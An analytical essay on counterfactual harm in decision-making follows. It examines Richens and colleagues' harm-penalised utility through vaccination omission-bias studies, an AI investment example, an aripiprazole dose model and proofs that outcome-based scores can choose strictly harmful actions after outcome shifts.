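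*Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 2012) reports that people were even more reluctant to vaccinate if the deaths would occur in a particular "risk group", although the overall probability of death was the same and no test could identify the group's members. The allergic patients on treatment 2 are such a group. Mentioning the group doesn't change the expected harm, so the additional reluctance must come from something else.

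The answers are somewhat related to how people behave. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues sent questionnaires to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Among other things, they asked whether the subscribers had vaccinated their children. Baron and Ritov cite this work as showing that omission bias is associated with mothers' resistance to vaccination. *Nudging Immunity* describes a study by DiBonaventura and Chapman in which adults who showed omission bias in hypothetical cases were less likely to accept a free flu vaccine.

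The nearest evidence here about doctors comes from people who were asked to imagine being one. Researchers in Ann Arbor asked 2,400 people online to imagine a flu with a 10% risk of death and a vaccine with a 5% risk, according to Scientific American. Infection Control Today's *Vaccinate or Not?* reports that 48% of those playing a patient chose the vaccine for themselves. The figure was 57% for those playing a parent, 63% for a physician advising one patient and 73% for a medical director deciding for many. If real doctors are similar, they may be less averse to causing harm than their patients are.

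### Objections to this evidence

In the classic vaccination experiments, people choose between acting and doing nothing. A doctor choosing between treatments 1 and 2 will act either way, so a dislike of acting can't explain a preference for treatment 1. The studies of airbags and of vaccines with unequal effects are better evidence about that preference.

Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, doubt that the vaccination studies show a general bias. They object, among other things, that asking subjects for a maximum acceptable risk requires them to make complicated trade-offs between probabilities and outcomes. They instead asked people to compare how serious a disease's symptoms and a vaccine's side effects were. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, report that 60% rated the two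 as equally serious and only 8% rated the side effects as more serious.

Jiménez and colleagues ran a more detailed test with 202 women, who imagined that their one-year-old was ill either from a vaccine or from the disease it prevents. The women rated the severity of 24 symptoms, and the cause made no difference to their ratings. The ratings measure how bad an illness seems, not how bad it is to cause one. Harm-penalised utility likewise gives a death the same utility whatever caused it, and penalises harm separately.

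Judgements about wrongdoing give a clearer result. In a 1991 experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron, a tennis player wants his opponent to eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. In one ending he recommends it, and in another he says nothing when the opponent chooses it himself. Ten of 33 subjects thought recommending it was worse, and none thought silence was worse. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom saw only one ending, so nobody could adjust their answer by comparing the two. People still judged the harmful action more immoral, by a little under half a standard deviation. They also thought the player who spoke had done more to cause the illness.

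Baron reports that the share of people who make the distinction ranges from none to over 90%, depending on the story. He argues that such an unstable preference can't be an essential part of morality, and he thinks it is a mistake. If a vaccine leaves fewer people ill and we oppose it to avoid causing harm ourselves, we put our own moral feelings ahead of what the people affected want. When experimenters asked subjects to consider the wishes of those people, most of the bias disappeared.

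Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, are more sympathetic, and suggest that it need not be an error to avoid harm from a product meant to protect you. The choice between the two cars is a difficult case for them, because avoiding the airbag nearly doubles the risk of death. Preferring treatment 1 is much easier to defend. It has the same survival rate as treatment 2, so a doctor who prefers it gives up nothing that Baron values.

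## An investment and a drug dose: penalising risk instead of harm

Investors have long discouraged gambles by subtracting a penalty for risk, usually measured by the variance, the average squared distance of an outcome from the mean. This penalty is factual, meaning that it doesn't depend on what would have happened under a different action. It needs only the marginal distribution of outcomes under each action, which researchers can estimate from a trial. If it also steered people away from harmful actions, they could avoid harm without a structural causal model.

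The penalty can't distinguish between treatments 1 and 2, because their equal survival rates give them the same variance, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. But money and symptom scores can vary in more ways than survival can, and an action that helps some people and hurts others will often increase the variance. Richens and colleagues therefore try the penalty on an investment and a drug dose.

### Alice's investment

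Alice has put $80 into the stock market. Her return follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The return is negative about one time in six, and she then owes money. She asks an AI assistant to manage the investment, and it finds three options. It can multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, which multiplies the return by K. It can make a trade that adds $10 to the return whatever the market does. Or it can cancel the investment and give Alice her $80 back. The default action is to leave the investment alone.

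An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, for an expected return of $2,000. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

Suppose instead that the assistant subtracts the variance multiplied by a weight β. Its scores for the three options are:

- Multiply by K: 100K − 10,000K²β
- Add $10: 110 − 10,000β
- Cancel: 80

The best multiple is K = 1/(200β), which gives a score of 1/(4β). (For weights below 1/4,000 this would exceed the limit, so the assistant multiplies by 20.)

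| Weight β | Multiply by the best K | Add $10 | Cancel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 250 | 100 | 80 | Multiply by 5 |
| 0.002 | 125 | 90 | 80 | Multiply by 2.5 |
| 0.003 | 83.3 | 80 | 80 | Multiply by 1.67 |
| 0.0032 | 78.1 | 78 | 80 | Cancel |
| 0.004 | 62.5 | 70 | 80 | Cancel |
| 0.01 | 25 | 10 | 80 | Cancel |

The assistant never makes the trade. The trade beats multiplying only if β is above roughly 0.0032, and it beats cancelling only if β is below 0.003, so one of the other two options is always better. Cancelling beats multiplying when 80 is greater than 1/(4β), which happens when β is above 1/320, or 0.003125. Richens and colleagues put this last threshold at 0.0032 in their main text, although their appendix has the correct figure.

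They also say that this assistant will "reduce or even cancel" the investment, but with these options the assistant never reduces it. Just below the threshold it multiplies the investment by 1.6, and just above it, it cancels the investment. It would choose a multiple below 1 only for weights above 0.005, where it cancels instead.

The trade does no harm, because it leaves Alice $10 better off in every possible market. Cancelling leaves her worse off whenever her return would have been above $80, which is 58% of the time, and its expected harm is about $51. (The expression in the appendix gives about $31, which is the benefit of cancelling, because of a sign error. The error doesn't change any assistant's choice.) Cancelling is therefore strictly harmful, meaning that another action has at least equal expected utility and lower expected counterfactual harm.

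A third assistant maximises harm-penalised utility, with a weight λ on harm. If it multiplies Alice's investment by K, where K is more than 1, she is worse off only when the market return is negative. Her original investment loses $8.33 on average, counting positive returns as zero loss, so the expected harm is 8.33(K − 1) and the score is 100K − 8.33(K − 1)λ. Each increase of 1 in K adds 100 to the score and subtracts 8.33λ, so raising K improves the score if λ is below about 12. At K = 20 the score is 2,000 − 158.3λ. This falls below the trade's score of 110 when λ exceeds 11.94, and the assistant then takes the certain $10.

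### How far the example reaches

With these numbers, the variance-penalising assistant never makes the trade, but if the trade added more than $11.25, it would do so for some weights close to 1/320. If cancelling weren't possible, it would make even the $10 trade for weights between about 0.0032 and 0.0078.

But changing the numbers doesn't remove the problem. Adding a fixed sum to the return doesn't change its variance, so the penalty on the trade is entirely for market swings that Alice had already accepted. If a trade adds *g* dollars, the assistant prefers to cancel whenever β is above (20 + *g*)/10,000, which is only 0.012 for a trade that adds $100.

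Cancelling on Alice's behalf might make sense if she were cautious enough to prefer a certain $80, because even with the extra $10 her return would fall below $80 about 38% of the time. Nothing in the example suggests that she is so cautious, since she chose to invest and Richens and colleagues measure her utility in dollars. If she were, a utility that counted large losses more heavily would better describe what she wants.

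The harm-averse assistant can still take large risks. Even with a harm weight of 10, it multiplies Alice's investment by 20. She then has a one in six chance of owing money, with an average debt of about $1,050 if that happens. The harm penalty grows only in proportion to the loss, so it gives no extra weight to ruin. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a harm-averse agent can handle risk badly. Alice might reasonably want her assistant to penalise both harm and risk.

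The example also doesn't rule out every factual measure. If the assistant multiplies the investment by 20, it can divide the return by 20 to find what Alice would have received, so a score based only on the action and the return could give the same value as the harm measure. If Alice knew that the trade was available, one could also give it a bonus in advance, as Richens and colleagues point out. But any such score, like the fixed fraction for deaths after treatment 2, fails after some outcome shift, which is a change in how actions produce outcomes that leaves the available actions and the utility the same.

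All these calculations assume that the market would have moved the same way whatever the assistant did. That is a safe assumption for an $80 investment, and anyone can look up the share prices afterwards. But after a patient takes a drug, there is no similar record of what would have happened otherwise.

### The best dose of aripiprazole

Aripiprazole is an antipsychotic drug. Crippa and Orsini (2016), in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, combined five randomised trials to estimate how its effect depends on the dose. The trials measured symptoms on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which has 30 items scored from 1 to 7. Richens and colleagues turn the result into a structural causal model:

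y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

f(a) = [a³ − 1.5(a − 10)₊³ + 0.5(a − 30)₊³] / 900

Here *y* is the patient's improvement in points and *a* is the dose in milligrams a day. A bracket with a small plus sign counts as zero if it is negative. The coefficient θ₁ sets how steeply the benefit rises at low doses, and θ₂ bends the curve down at higher ones. In the harm model both coefficients vary randomly, θ₁ with mean 0.937 and variance 0.03, and θ₂ with mean −1.156 and variance 0.10. The noise term ε covers everything else that affects the patient's score.

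Utility is the improvement in points, and the default action is a dose of zero. The average improvement due to the drug peaks at 10.4 points with a dose of 19.3 mg.

To calculate the harm, Richens and colleagues derive a formula for cases in which a single random draw from a normal distribution determines a patient's outcome under every action. Let *m* be the gain in average utility over the default, and let *s* be the difference between the standard deviations under the two actions, ignoring its sign. Then:

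expected harm = (s/√(2π)) × e^(−m²/(2s²)) + (m/2) × [erf(m/(s√2)) − 1]

The error function, erf, is a standard function for finding areas under a bell curve. The formula works because the difference between a patient's two outcomes also follows a bell curve, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The harm is the average amount by which this difference falls below zero, counting patients with a positive difference as zero. For Alice's investment, *m* and *s* are both 100(K − 1) dollars, which gives the harm of $8.33 for each extra multiple.

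For aripiprazole, the background noise is the same with and without the drug, so it cancels, leaving *s* = √(0.03a² + 0.10f(a)²). At 19.3 mg, *m* is 10.40 and *s* is 3.95, and the two terms of the formula are 0.0497 and −0.0444. The expected harm is their sum, about 0.0053 points.

| Daily dose | Average improvement over no drug | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 19.3 mg | 10.40 points | 0.0053 points |
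| 18.3 mg | 10.38 points | 0.0026 points |
| 17.3 mg | 10.31 points | 0.0012 points |
| 16.3 mg | 10.19 points | 0.0005 points |

The best dose falls from 19.3 mg to about 18.7 mg with a weight of 10 on harm, and to 17.3 mg with a weight of 100. Lowering the dose to 18.3 mg halves the harm and reduces the effect by 0.2%, while lowering it to 16.3 mg cuts the harm by 90% and the effect by 2%.

The penalty has this effect because the curve is nearly flat at the top. At 19.3 mg the total benefit is about 2,000 times the total harm, so a weight of 100 on harm is no reason to withhold the drug. But raising the dose from 17.3 mg to 19.3 mg adds only 0.09 points of improvement and 0.004 points of harm, or about 22 points of improvement per point of harm. A doctor who gives harm a weight of 100 would need at least 100 points of improvement per point of harm to justify the increase.

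### How much harm a 90% cut removes

Richens and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility while ignoring harm "will often result in extreme harm values". But the harm at 19.3 mg is extreme only relative to the harm at slightly lower doses. Cutting it by 90% lowers expected harm by less than 0.005 points and average improvement by 0.21 points, a loss of about 44 points of improvement for each point of harm avoided.

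For comparison, Si, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of the Minimum Clinically Important Difference in Symptoms and Functions*, estimated the smallest change on this scale that matters to patients. Their estimates for acutely ill patients in China ranged from 14 to 31.5 points, depending on the method. They cite earlier estimates of 15.3 points and of 4.25 to 8.3 points. The lower estimate came from linking symptom scores to whether patients found work.

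In this model, the tiny average harm does not hide serious harm to a few patients, which matters because these thresholds are for individuals. At 19.3 mg, about one patient in 230 does worse than they would have without the drug, by 1.2 points on average. At 16.3 mg, about one in 1,700 does worse, by 0.8 points on average. Even at the higher dose, only about one patient in 10,000 loses 4.25 points or more.

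The model leaves out side effects, which could be a better reason to lower the dose. Crippa and Orsini mention them when they note that 10.4 mg gives 80% of the maximum effect. The peak at 19.3 mg is uncertain. Crippa and Orsini estimate an average improvement of 9.95 points at 15 mg and 10.38 at 20 mg, and the 95% confidence interval for each extends about 3 points either way.

More recent evidence favours lower doses on effectiveness alone. Lin, Siafis and colleagues (2026), in *Positive and Negative Symptoms Changes in Schizophrenia Patients on Antipsychotic Treatment*, combined 11 studies of aripiprazole in adults with acute episodes. They found that the drug's effect levels off at about 12 mg, both for positive symptoms, such as hallucinations, and for negative ones, such as social withdrawal. A doctor who accepts this finding has little reason to prescribe 19.3 mg, even without a penalty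 on harm.

### What the variances describe

The harm model treats 0.03 and 0.10 as measures of how differently patients respond to the drug. In Crippa and Orsini's analysis, however, they are the squared standard errors of θ₁ and θ₂. They measure uncertainty about the average curve after combining the five trials, not differences between patients, and Crippa and Orsini use them to draw the curve's confidence interval. The method has a separate term for the variance between trials.

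If researchers ran hundreds more trials, the standard errors would shrink towards zero, and so would the calculated harm of 0.0053 points, even if the same patients did badly on the drug. The model's figure of one patient in 230 is the chance that 19.3 mg is worse than a placebo on average.

Even that chance is too high, because Richens and colleagues assume for simplicity that the coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ are independent. Crippa and Orsini report a covariance of −0.05 between the errors in the two. If the trials overestimated how steeply the benefit rises at first, they probably also overestimated how sharply the curve bends, so the errors partly cancel. Including the covariance reduces *s* at 19.3 mg from 3.95 to 1.66, and the expected harm falls to less than a billionth of a point.

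The harm penalty would then have almost no effect on the dose. The method could still be useful with variances that describe patients, but a psychiatrist can't use the figures for aripiprazole to work out how many patients the drug harms.

### The same patient without the drug

Patients in the five trials varied widely in how much they improved. Within each treatment group, the standard deviation of the improvement is between 18 and 29 points, far larger than any figure in the harm calculation. The harm model treats this variation as background noise, ε, and cancels it by assuming that each patient would have had exactly the same ε without the drug. Under this assumption, a patient who improved by 25 points more than average on aripiprazole would also have improved by 25 points more than average on no drug.

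Some of the variation probably does work like this. Some patients are already recovering when a trial starts and would do well in either group. Some of the rest is error in rating symptoms, which isn't harm. But a patient might also respond unusually well or badly to the drug itself, and the trials can't show how often this happens.

To see how much the assumption matters, suppose scores have a standard deviation of 23 points both with and without the drug, the drug improves them by 10.4 points on average, and all the distributions are normal. The remaining unknown is the correlation between a patient's outcome with the drug and their outcome without it. A correlation of 1 means the two always move together, and 0 means one gives no information about the other.

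| Correlation between a patient's two outcomes | Patients worse off on the drug | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 points |
| 0.9 | 16% | 0.8 points |
| 0.5 | 33% | 4.9 points |
| 0 | 37% | 8.4 points |

A trial would give the same results in all four rows. Even with a correlation as high as 0.9, the expected harm is about 160 times the published model's figure.

Comparing how much outcomes vary on the drug and on a placebo is not enough to establish the correlation. In these five trials the standard deviations are about the same at every dose, which suggests that the drug has much the same effect on everyone. If the effect differed between patients and was unrelated to how they would have fared anyway, outcomes would vary more in the treated groups. But the effect could differ a great deal between patients without increasing that variation if the drug helped most those who would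 otherwise have done worst.

This problem has already come up in research on antipsychotics in general. *Understanding variability* (2024) describes two analyses by McCutcheon and colleagues of the same 17,202 patients. In the first, they assumed that patients who respond well to a placebo also benefit more from the drug, and found that response to treatment varied less among patients on antipsychotics than among those on a placebo. In the second, they found evidence that patients who respond well to a placebo benefit less from the drug, and concluded that response varied more on antipsychotics. This evidence is a reason to doubt the aripiprazole model, in which the drug's effect is unrelated to how a patient would have done without it.

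### When the variance penalty picks the wrong dose

In the original dose model, a variance penalty works as a substitute for a harm penalty. The variance rises with the dose, so penalising it also leads to lower doses. A weight of about 0.09 on the variance selects 16.3 mg, the dose that cuts the calculated harm by 90%.

Richens and colleagues then change the model so that untreated patients vary more and the drug evens out their differences:

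y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε + η(10 − 0.5a)

The new term, η, is a random draw with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It adds variation with a standard deviation of 10 points among patients on no drug, 5 points at 10 mg and zero at 20 mg. The average effect of each dose is unchanged, so 19.3 mg is still the best dose on average. The variance now falls until the dose reaches about 16.7 mg and then rises, so a doctor who penalises variance chooses a dose between 16.7 mg and 19.3 mg, depending on how heavily they penalise it.

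Richens and colleagues say that any such dose has a lower average benefit and a higher expected harm than 19.3 mg, which would make it strictly harmful. They are right about the average benefit, but whether the expected harm is higher depends on how the random terms are related within the same patient.

Suppose first that a single random draw determines all of a patient's luck, apart from the background noise that cancels. Someone who would do unusually well without the drug then also responds unusually well to it. The formula for expected harm requires this assumption, and under it Richens and colleagues are right.

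The equation, however, has η as a separate term. A patient whose η is 2 would therefore improve by 20 points without the drug. At 19.3 mg she keeps only 0.7 of those points and gains 10.4 from the drug, if she responds to it as the average patient does. That leaves her about 9 points worse off than if she were untreated. At 16.7 mg she keeps 3.3 points and gains 10.2, so she is only 6.5 points worse off. The higher dose suppresses more of the recovery she would have had untreated.

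| | 16.7 mg | 19.3 mg |
|---|---|---|
| **Average improvement over no drug** | 10.2 points | 10.4 points |
| **Expected harm if one draw determines everything** | 0.14 points | 0.10 points |
| **Expected harm if η is separate** | 0.56 points | 0.88 points |

If we take the equation as written, the variance penalty leads to a less harmful dose, and the published example fails. But the variance at each dose and the marginal distributions are the same whether or not η is separate, so a doctor who penalises variance would choose the same dose in both cases, and in one of them that dose would be strictly harmful.

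## The general proofs: what no outcome-based score can do

In the last dose example, the harm depended on how a patient's outcome on the drug was related to the outcome she would have had without it, which no trial can observe. Richens and colleagues use the same limitation to prove that, for any score based on actions and outcomes, the world could change in a way that makes the highest-scoring action needlessly harmful. The proof uses little more than addition. However, the theorem as published omits an exception.

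### What the theorems say

The theorems write a factual score as J(a, x, y), where *a* is the action, *x* the circumstances and *y* the outcome. The decision-maker picks the action with the highest average score:

E[J | a, x] = Σ P(y | a, x) × J(a, x, y)

J could be the patient's utility or, for example, a rating from a human reviewer.

To judge these choices, Richens and colleagues use the idea of a strictly harmful action. In symbols, an action *a* is strictly harmful if there is another action *a′* for which

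E[U | a′, x] ≥ E[U | a, x] and E[h | a′, x] < E[h | a, x]

where U is the patient's utility and *h* is counterfactual harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available, because both have a survival rate of 80% and treatment 1 does less harm. Anyone who gives harm a positive weight, however small, would reject a strictly harmful action.

The test for strict harm is lenient. If treatment 2 had a survival rate of 80.1%, it would no longer be strictly harmful, because someone who gave harm a weight below about 0.01 would prefer it to treatment 1. It would still kill almost 10% of patients who would have lived without it.

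A score is strictly harmful in a given world if any of its top-ranked actions is strictly harmful in that world. Ties therefore count against a score, because the decision-maker could pick the worse of two tied actions.

The theorems concern outcome shifts, such as those caused by a new strain of a disease or a new ingredient in a drug. A shift can change either the background factors that affect the outcome or the equation that determines the outcome from those factors.

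The theorems also need a condition called outcome dependence. For every pair of different actions *i* and *j* in a given set,

max U(aᵢ, x, y) > min U(aⱼ, x, y)

where the maximum and minimum are over all possible outcomes *y*. In words, the best result of each action is better than the worst result of each of the others. The condition fails for a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated, but nobody needs data on outcomes to choose for that patient.

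Richens and colleagues then prove three results:

- **Theorem 2.** Maximising harm-penalised utility, with any positive weight on harm, is never strictly harmful.
- **Theorem 3.** If outcome dependence holds for the default action and one other action, some outcome shift makes maximising expected utility strictly harmful.
- **Theorem 4.** If outcome dependence holds for the default action and two other actions, then for any factual score, some outcome shift makes maximising that score strictly harmful.

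Theorem 2 follows almost directly from the definitions. Suppose an action has the highest value of U − λh, and another action has at least as much utility and less harm. Then the other action has a higher value of U − λh, which is a contradiction. (The published proof has a plus sign where the minus should be, but the argument is sound.)

For Theorem 3, suppose half of patients survive without treatment, which is the default, and half survive on a drug. Suppose also that whether a patient would survive untreated is independent of whether they would survive on the drug. Then 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of patients would live untreated and die on the drug, so the drug has a harm of 0.25. The default has a harm of 0 because harm is measured relative to it. The survival rates are equal, so a doctor who maximises expected utility may choose either option, and choosing the drug is strictly harmful.

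Theorem 3 is narrower than it sounds. Other actions can match the highest expected utility but not exceed it, so maximising expected utility can be strictly harmful only when there is an exact tie. With two actions, a doctor can avoid this harm without a causal model by choosing the default whenever the two tie. Theorem 4 covers scores with tie-breaking rules and bonuses of this sort.

### One set of survival rates, two worlds

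Suppose half of patients would survive untreated, half would survive on drug R, and half would survive on drug S. If these three outcomes are independent, each drug has a harm of 0.25.

Which patients survive on R can change while the number who survive stays the same. In world 1, R more often kills patients who would have lived untreated and more often saves those who would have died untreated. In world 2, it does both less often. Whether a patient would survive on S remains independent of the other two outcomes.

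| | Independent outcomes | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would survive untreated and on R** | 25% | 15% | 35% |
| **Would survive only if untreated** | 25% | 35% | 15% |
| **Would survive only on R** | 25% | 35% | 15% |
| **Would die either way** | 25% | 15% | 35% |
| **Survival rate untreated** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Survival rate on R** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Survival rate on S** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
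| **Harm of R** | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| **Harm of S** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose a doctor has to choose between R and S using a factual score. The average score for R is 0.5 × J(R, survival) + 0.5 × J(R, death), which is the same in both worlds, and so is the average score for S. There are three possibilities:

- If the score ranks R above S, the doctor chooses R in world 1, where S has the same survival rate and less harm.
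- If it ranks S above R, the doctor chooses S in world 2, where R has the same survival rate and less harm.
- If it ranks them equally, the doctor may choose the more harmful drug in either world.

The score therefore permits a strictly harmful choice in at least one of the worlds. Both are outcome shifts from any world with the same actions and utility, which is all that the theorem requires. (The published formula works by adding a constant to some cells of the table and subtracting it from others. Richens and colleagues say that a positive constant raises the harm, when in fact it lowers it, but the proof only needs one world of each kind.)

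The argument doesn't depend on the score being an average. A median or a variance penalty also uses only the marginal distributions, so it ranks R and S the same way in both worlds.

To extend the proof beyond survival, Richens and colleagues first show that a model with independent outcomes can produce any set of outcome rates by giving each person a separate random draw for every action. They then restrict each action to its best and worst outcomes and choose probabilities that give all three actions the same expected utility. This is possible because outcome dependence guarantees that the actions' ranges of utility overlap.

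The two drugs may then start with different harms. For example, if S has side effects that lower every patient's utility by 0.1, and 60% of patients survive on it, its expected utility is still 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, but its harm is now 0.27. The extra 0.02 comes from the 20% of patients who would die with or without S, and who now also suffer the side effects.

Richens and colleagues deal with this by mixing the more harmful action with the default. If the doctor gives S to 25 patients in every 27, chosen at random, and leaves the other two untreated, the harm is 0.27 × 25/27 = 0.25. Expected utility is still 0.5, because the default has the same expected utility as S. The doctor now chooses between R and this mixture, which start with the same harm. The rest of the proof works as before.

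### Human feedback and penalties for particular deaths

A hospital that knows treatment 2 can kill might count each death after treatment 2 as half a harm. With a weight of 0.5 on harm, each of these deaths subtracts 0.25 from the score. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.75, the same as under harm-penalised utility.

But suppose we swap the two treatments' effects. Treatment 1 now has an ingredient that kills the 20% of patients who are allergic to it, and it cures everyone else. Treatment 2 now cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Both survival rates are still 80%, so the scores haven't changed and the hospital still chooses treatment 1, even though that choice is now strictly harmful.

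This failure can also occur without an exact tie. If the new version of treatment 2 had a survival rate of 83% and still killed nobody, it would score 0.83 − 0.17 × 0.25, or about 0.79. The hospital would still choose treatment 1, which saves fewer people overall and kills 10% of patients who would have lived untreated.

The same problem arises if the penalty comes from human feedback. Richens and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that manages a patient's health. The patient and her clinicians give it feedback that penalises harmful actions, judged against standard treatments. The assistant appears safe, so its developers deploy it widely. But if the feedback amounts to a number for each combination of action, circumstances and outcome, it is a factual score, and some outcome shift makes that score strictly harmful. Retraining, in their sense, doesn't help, because the assistant learns the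 new outcome rates but the score stays the same.

If the clinicians learned about the new ingredient after the shift and worked out which patients it would kill, they could change their ratings to penalise deaths after treatment 1 instead. That would solve the problem, but only because the clinicians had supplied the causal knowledge. If they saw only the treatments and the survival rates, they would have no reason to change their ratings.

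Recording the cause of death doesn't remove the problem either, because death certificates don't show whether patients allergic to a drug would have recovered untreated or died of the disease. If a shift changed which of these two groups had the allergy, the certificates would look the same.

### A score that always chooses the default

One kind of factual score is never strictly harmful. Suppose a score is 1 if the doctor takes the default action and 0 otherwise, whatever happens to the patient. A doctor who maximises it always takes the default action, which has a harm of 0. Harm can't be negative, so no other action is less harmful.

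This contradicts the wording of Theorem 4, which covers "any" factual score. The proof avoids the problem by not letting the doctor take the default. The doctor may choose only between R and S, or between one of them and a mixture. The theorem is correct with this restriction, but otherwise needs an exception for scores that always choose the default.

The exception is of little use to a hospital, since a doctor who never treats anyone does no counterfactual harm but also no good. It is also narrow. Suppose the score adds a bonus of 0.2 for leaving a patient untreated. In the original example, no treatment then scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, while treatments 1 and 2 both score 0.8. The doctor therefore picks a treatment, even though the default of no treatment is available, and may pick the one that kills.

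The same method works for any score that ever ranks a drug above the default, at least when the only outcomes are survival and death. We start with survival rates at which the score ranks the drug above the default, then add a second drug with the same survival rate as the first. Either one of the drugs now ranks first or the two tie for first. Without changing the survival rates, we can then choose which patients survive on each drug so that a top-ranked drug does more harm than the other.

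### Some shifts, not all of them

By Theorem 4, every score fails under at least one outcome shift. The theorem does not imply that a score fails under every shift, or that the shifts where it fails are likely. For example, the score that penalises deaths after treatment 2 is not strictly harmful after any shift in which treatment 1 still kills nobody and the hospital still prefers treatment 1, because treatment 1 then has a harm of 0 and no treatment can have less.

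Richens and colleagues conclude that factual scores can't avoid harm "robustly", which fits the theorem. They are less careful in their abstract, where they write that standard algorithms are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies following distributional shifts", which could mean any shift. To know its actual risk, a hospital would have to estimate how often drugs and diseases change in the relevant way and how much harm would result, because the theorem doesn't provide either figure.

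The shifts in the proof are worrying for a different reason. They don't change the outcome rates. A hospital would probably notice if survival fell from 80% to 60%, but it could not tell from survival rates that treatment 1 had started to kill some patients and save an equal number of others.

### What harm-penalised utility has to be given

The argument doesn't apply to harm-penalised utility because that utility is calculated from the structural causal model as well as from outcomes. Theorem 2 assumes that the model is correct for whichever world the decision-maker is in. When the two treatments swap places, a doctor using harm-penalised utility gets a new model that gives treatment 1 a harm of 0.1 and treatment 2 a harm of 0, while a doctor using a factual score has to keep the old score.

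If the doctor who penalises harm also had to keep the old model, both doctors would make the same mistake. Under the old model, treatment 1 has a harm of 0, so it still has the highest harm-penalised utility. New trials wouldn't correct the model, because their results would match its predictions. The doctor would need another kind of evidence, such as laboratory work on the new ingredient.

This difficulty extends beyond the example. Under the causal hierarchy theorem, described in *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023), there are usually two causal models that give the same answers about every intervention but different answers about counterfactuals. An exception is a disease that kills every untreated patient, where a trial can show that treatment doesn't worsen anyone's survival. Such exceptions are rare in a precise sense, because the theorem, which *Certifying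 Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) credits to Bareinboim and colleagues, holds for almost all structural causal models.

Knowing which variables affect each other isn't enough either. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) illustrates this with one cause and one effect, each either present or absent. If the cause is a treatment and the effect is survival, the unknowns are the four inner cells of the joint distribution. A trial fixes two survival rates, and the four cells must add up to 100%. That gives three equations for four unknowns, so a range of models generally fits.

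Richens and colleagues acknowledge that we are unlikely to know the model in complex settings. They hope approximate models will be good enough, and point to deep learning systems that generate counterfactual medical images, such as a patient's brain scan as it would have looked without multiple sclerosis. They note that simulations are an exception, because a programmer can rerun them with the same random draws and a different action. For real patients, they suggest using an upper limit on the harm, which trial data can provide.

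Together, Theorems 2 and 4 show that avoiding strictly harmful choices in every world requires information that observed outcomes don't provide. They don't show that a doctor with only trial data should switch to harm-penalised utility, because that doctor can't calculate it.

### Which preferences a trial can serve

Theorem 4 shows what scores miss when they ignore unrealised outcomes. One can also ask which preferences about unrealised outcomes a trial could help someone satisfy. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, give a complete answer for cases with a limited number of actions and outcomes.

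The analysis lets the value of an action depend on what would have happened to the person under every available action. It uses losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed. It assumes that treatment was assigned at random, or as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics, and that everyone had some chance of receiving each treatment. An expected utility is identifiable if all joint distributions that would produce the same data give it the same value.

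Their theorem says that differences in expected utility between actions are identifiable exactly when the utility is additive, meaning that it has the form

u(d; y₀, y₁, …) = w₀(d, y₀) + w₁(d, y₁) + … + c(y₀, y₁, …)

Here *d* is the chosen action, y₀ is the outcome under action 0, y₁ is the outcome under action 1, and so on. Each *w* depends on the chosen action and on one potential outcome. The last term, *c*, can combine the potential outcomes in any way, but it doesn't depend on the chosen action, so it cancels when we compare actions. Without *c*, the expected utility itself is identifiable, not just the differences between actions.

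One half of the proof is easy because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the average of each *w* depends on only one marginal distribution, which a trial can estimate.

The other half uses the same trick as the two worlds above. Take two actions and two outcomes, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. Let g(y₀, y₁) be the gain in utility from treating a patient who would have outcome y₀ untreated and y₁ treated. Now move a small share of patients, ε, into each of the groups "survive either way" and "die either way", and take the same share out of each of the groups "saved" and "killed". Neither survival rate changes, but the expected gain from treatment changes by

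ε × [g(1, 1) + g(0, 0) − g(1, 0) − g(0, 1)]

If a trial can identify the expected gain, this change has to be zero, so the bracket has to be zero. We can then rearrange it to get

g(y₀, y₁) = g(y₀, 0) + g(0, y₁) − g(0, 0)

which is a sum of terms that each involve at most one potential outcome.

For larger problems, Koch and Imai use a matrix to map the joint distribution to the marginal distributions. Some changes to the joint distribution leave every marginal distribution unchanged, and none of these changes can affect an identifiable utility. A standard result in linear algebra then shows that the utility difference is a combination of the matrix's rows, each of which refers to a single potential outcome.

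### Why harm fails the test

With no treatment as the default, a treated patient suffers harm if they would have survived untreated (y₀ = 1) and die on the treatment (y₁ = 0). The harm is therefore

h = y₀ × (1 − y₁) = y₀ − y₀y₁

The product y₀y₁ equals 1 only for patients who would survive either way, so its average is the share of such patients. That share is one of the inner cells that no trial measures. No sum of separate terms in y₀ and y₁ can replace the product.

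Benefit is y₁ × (1 − y₀) = y₁ − y₀y₁. Harm contains the same product, y₀y₁, so it cancels when we subtract harm from benefit.

Under harm-penalised utility, the gain from treatment is 0 for patients whose outcome it doesn't change, 1 for those it saves and −(1 + λ) for those it kills. The bracket in the proof is then 0 + 0 + (1 + λ) − 1 = λ, so the expected gain is identifiable only if λ, the weight on harm, is zero.

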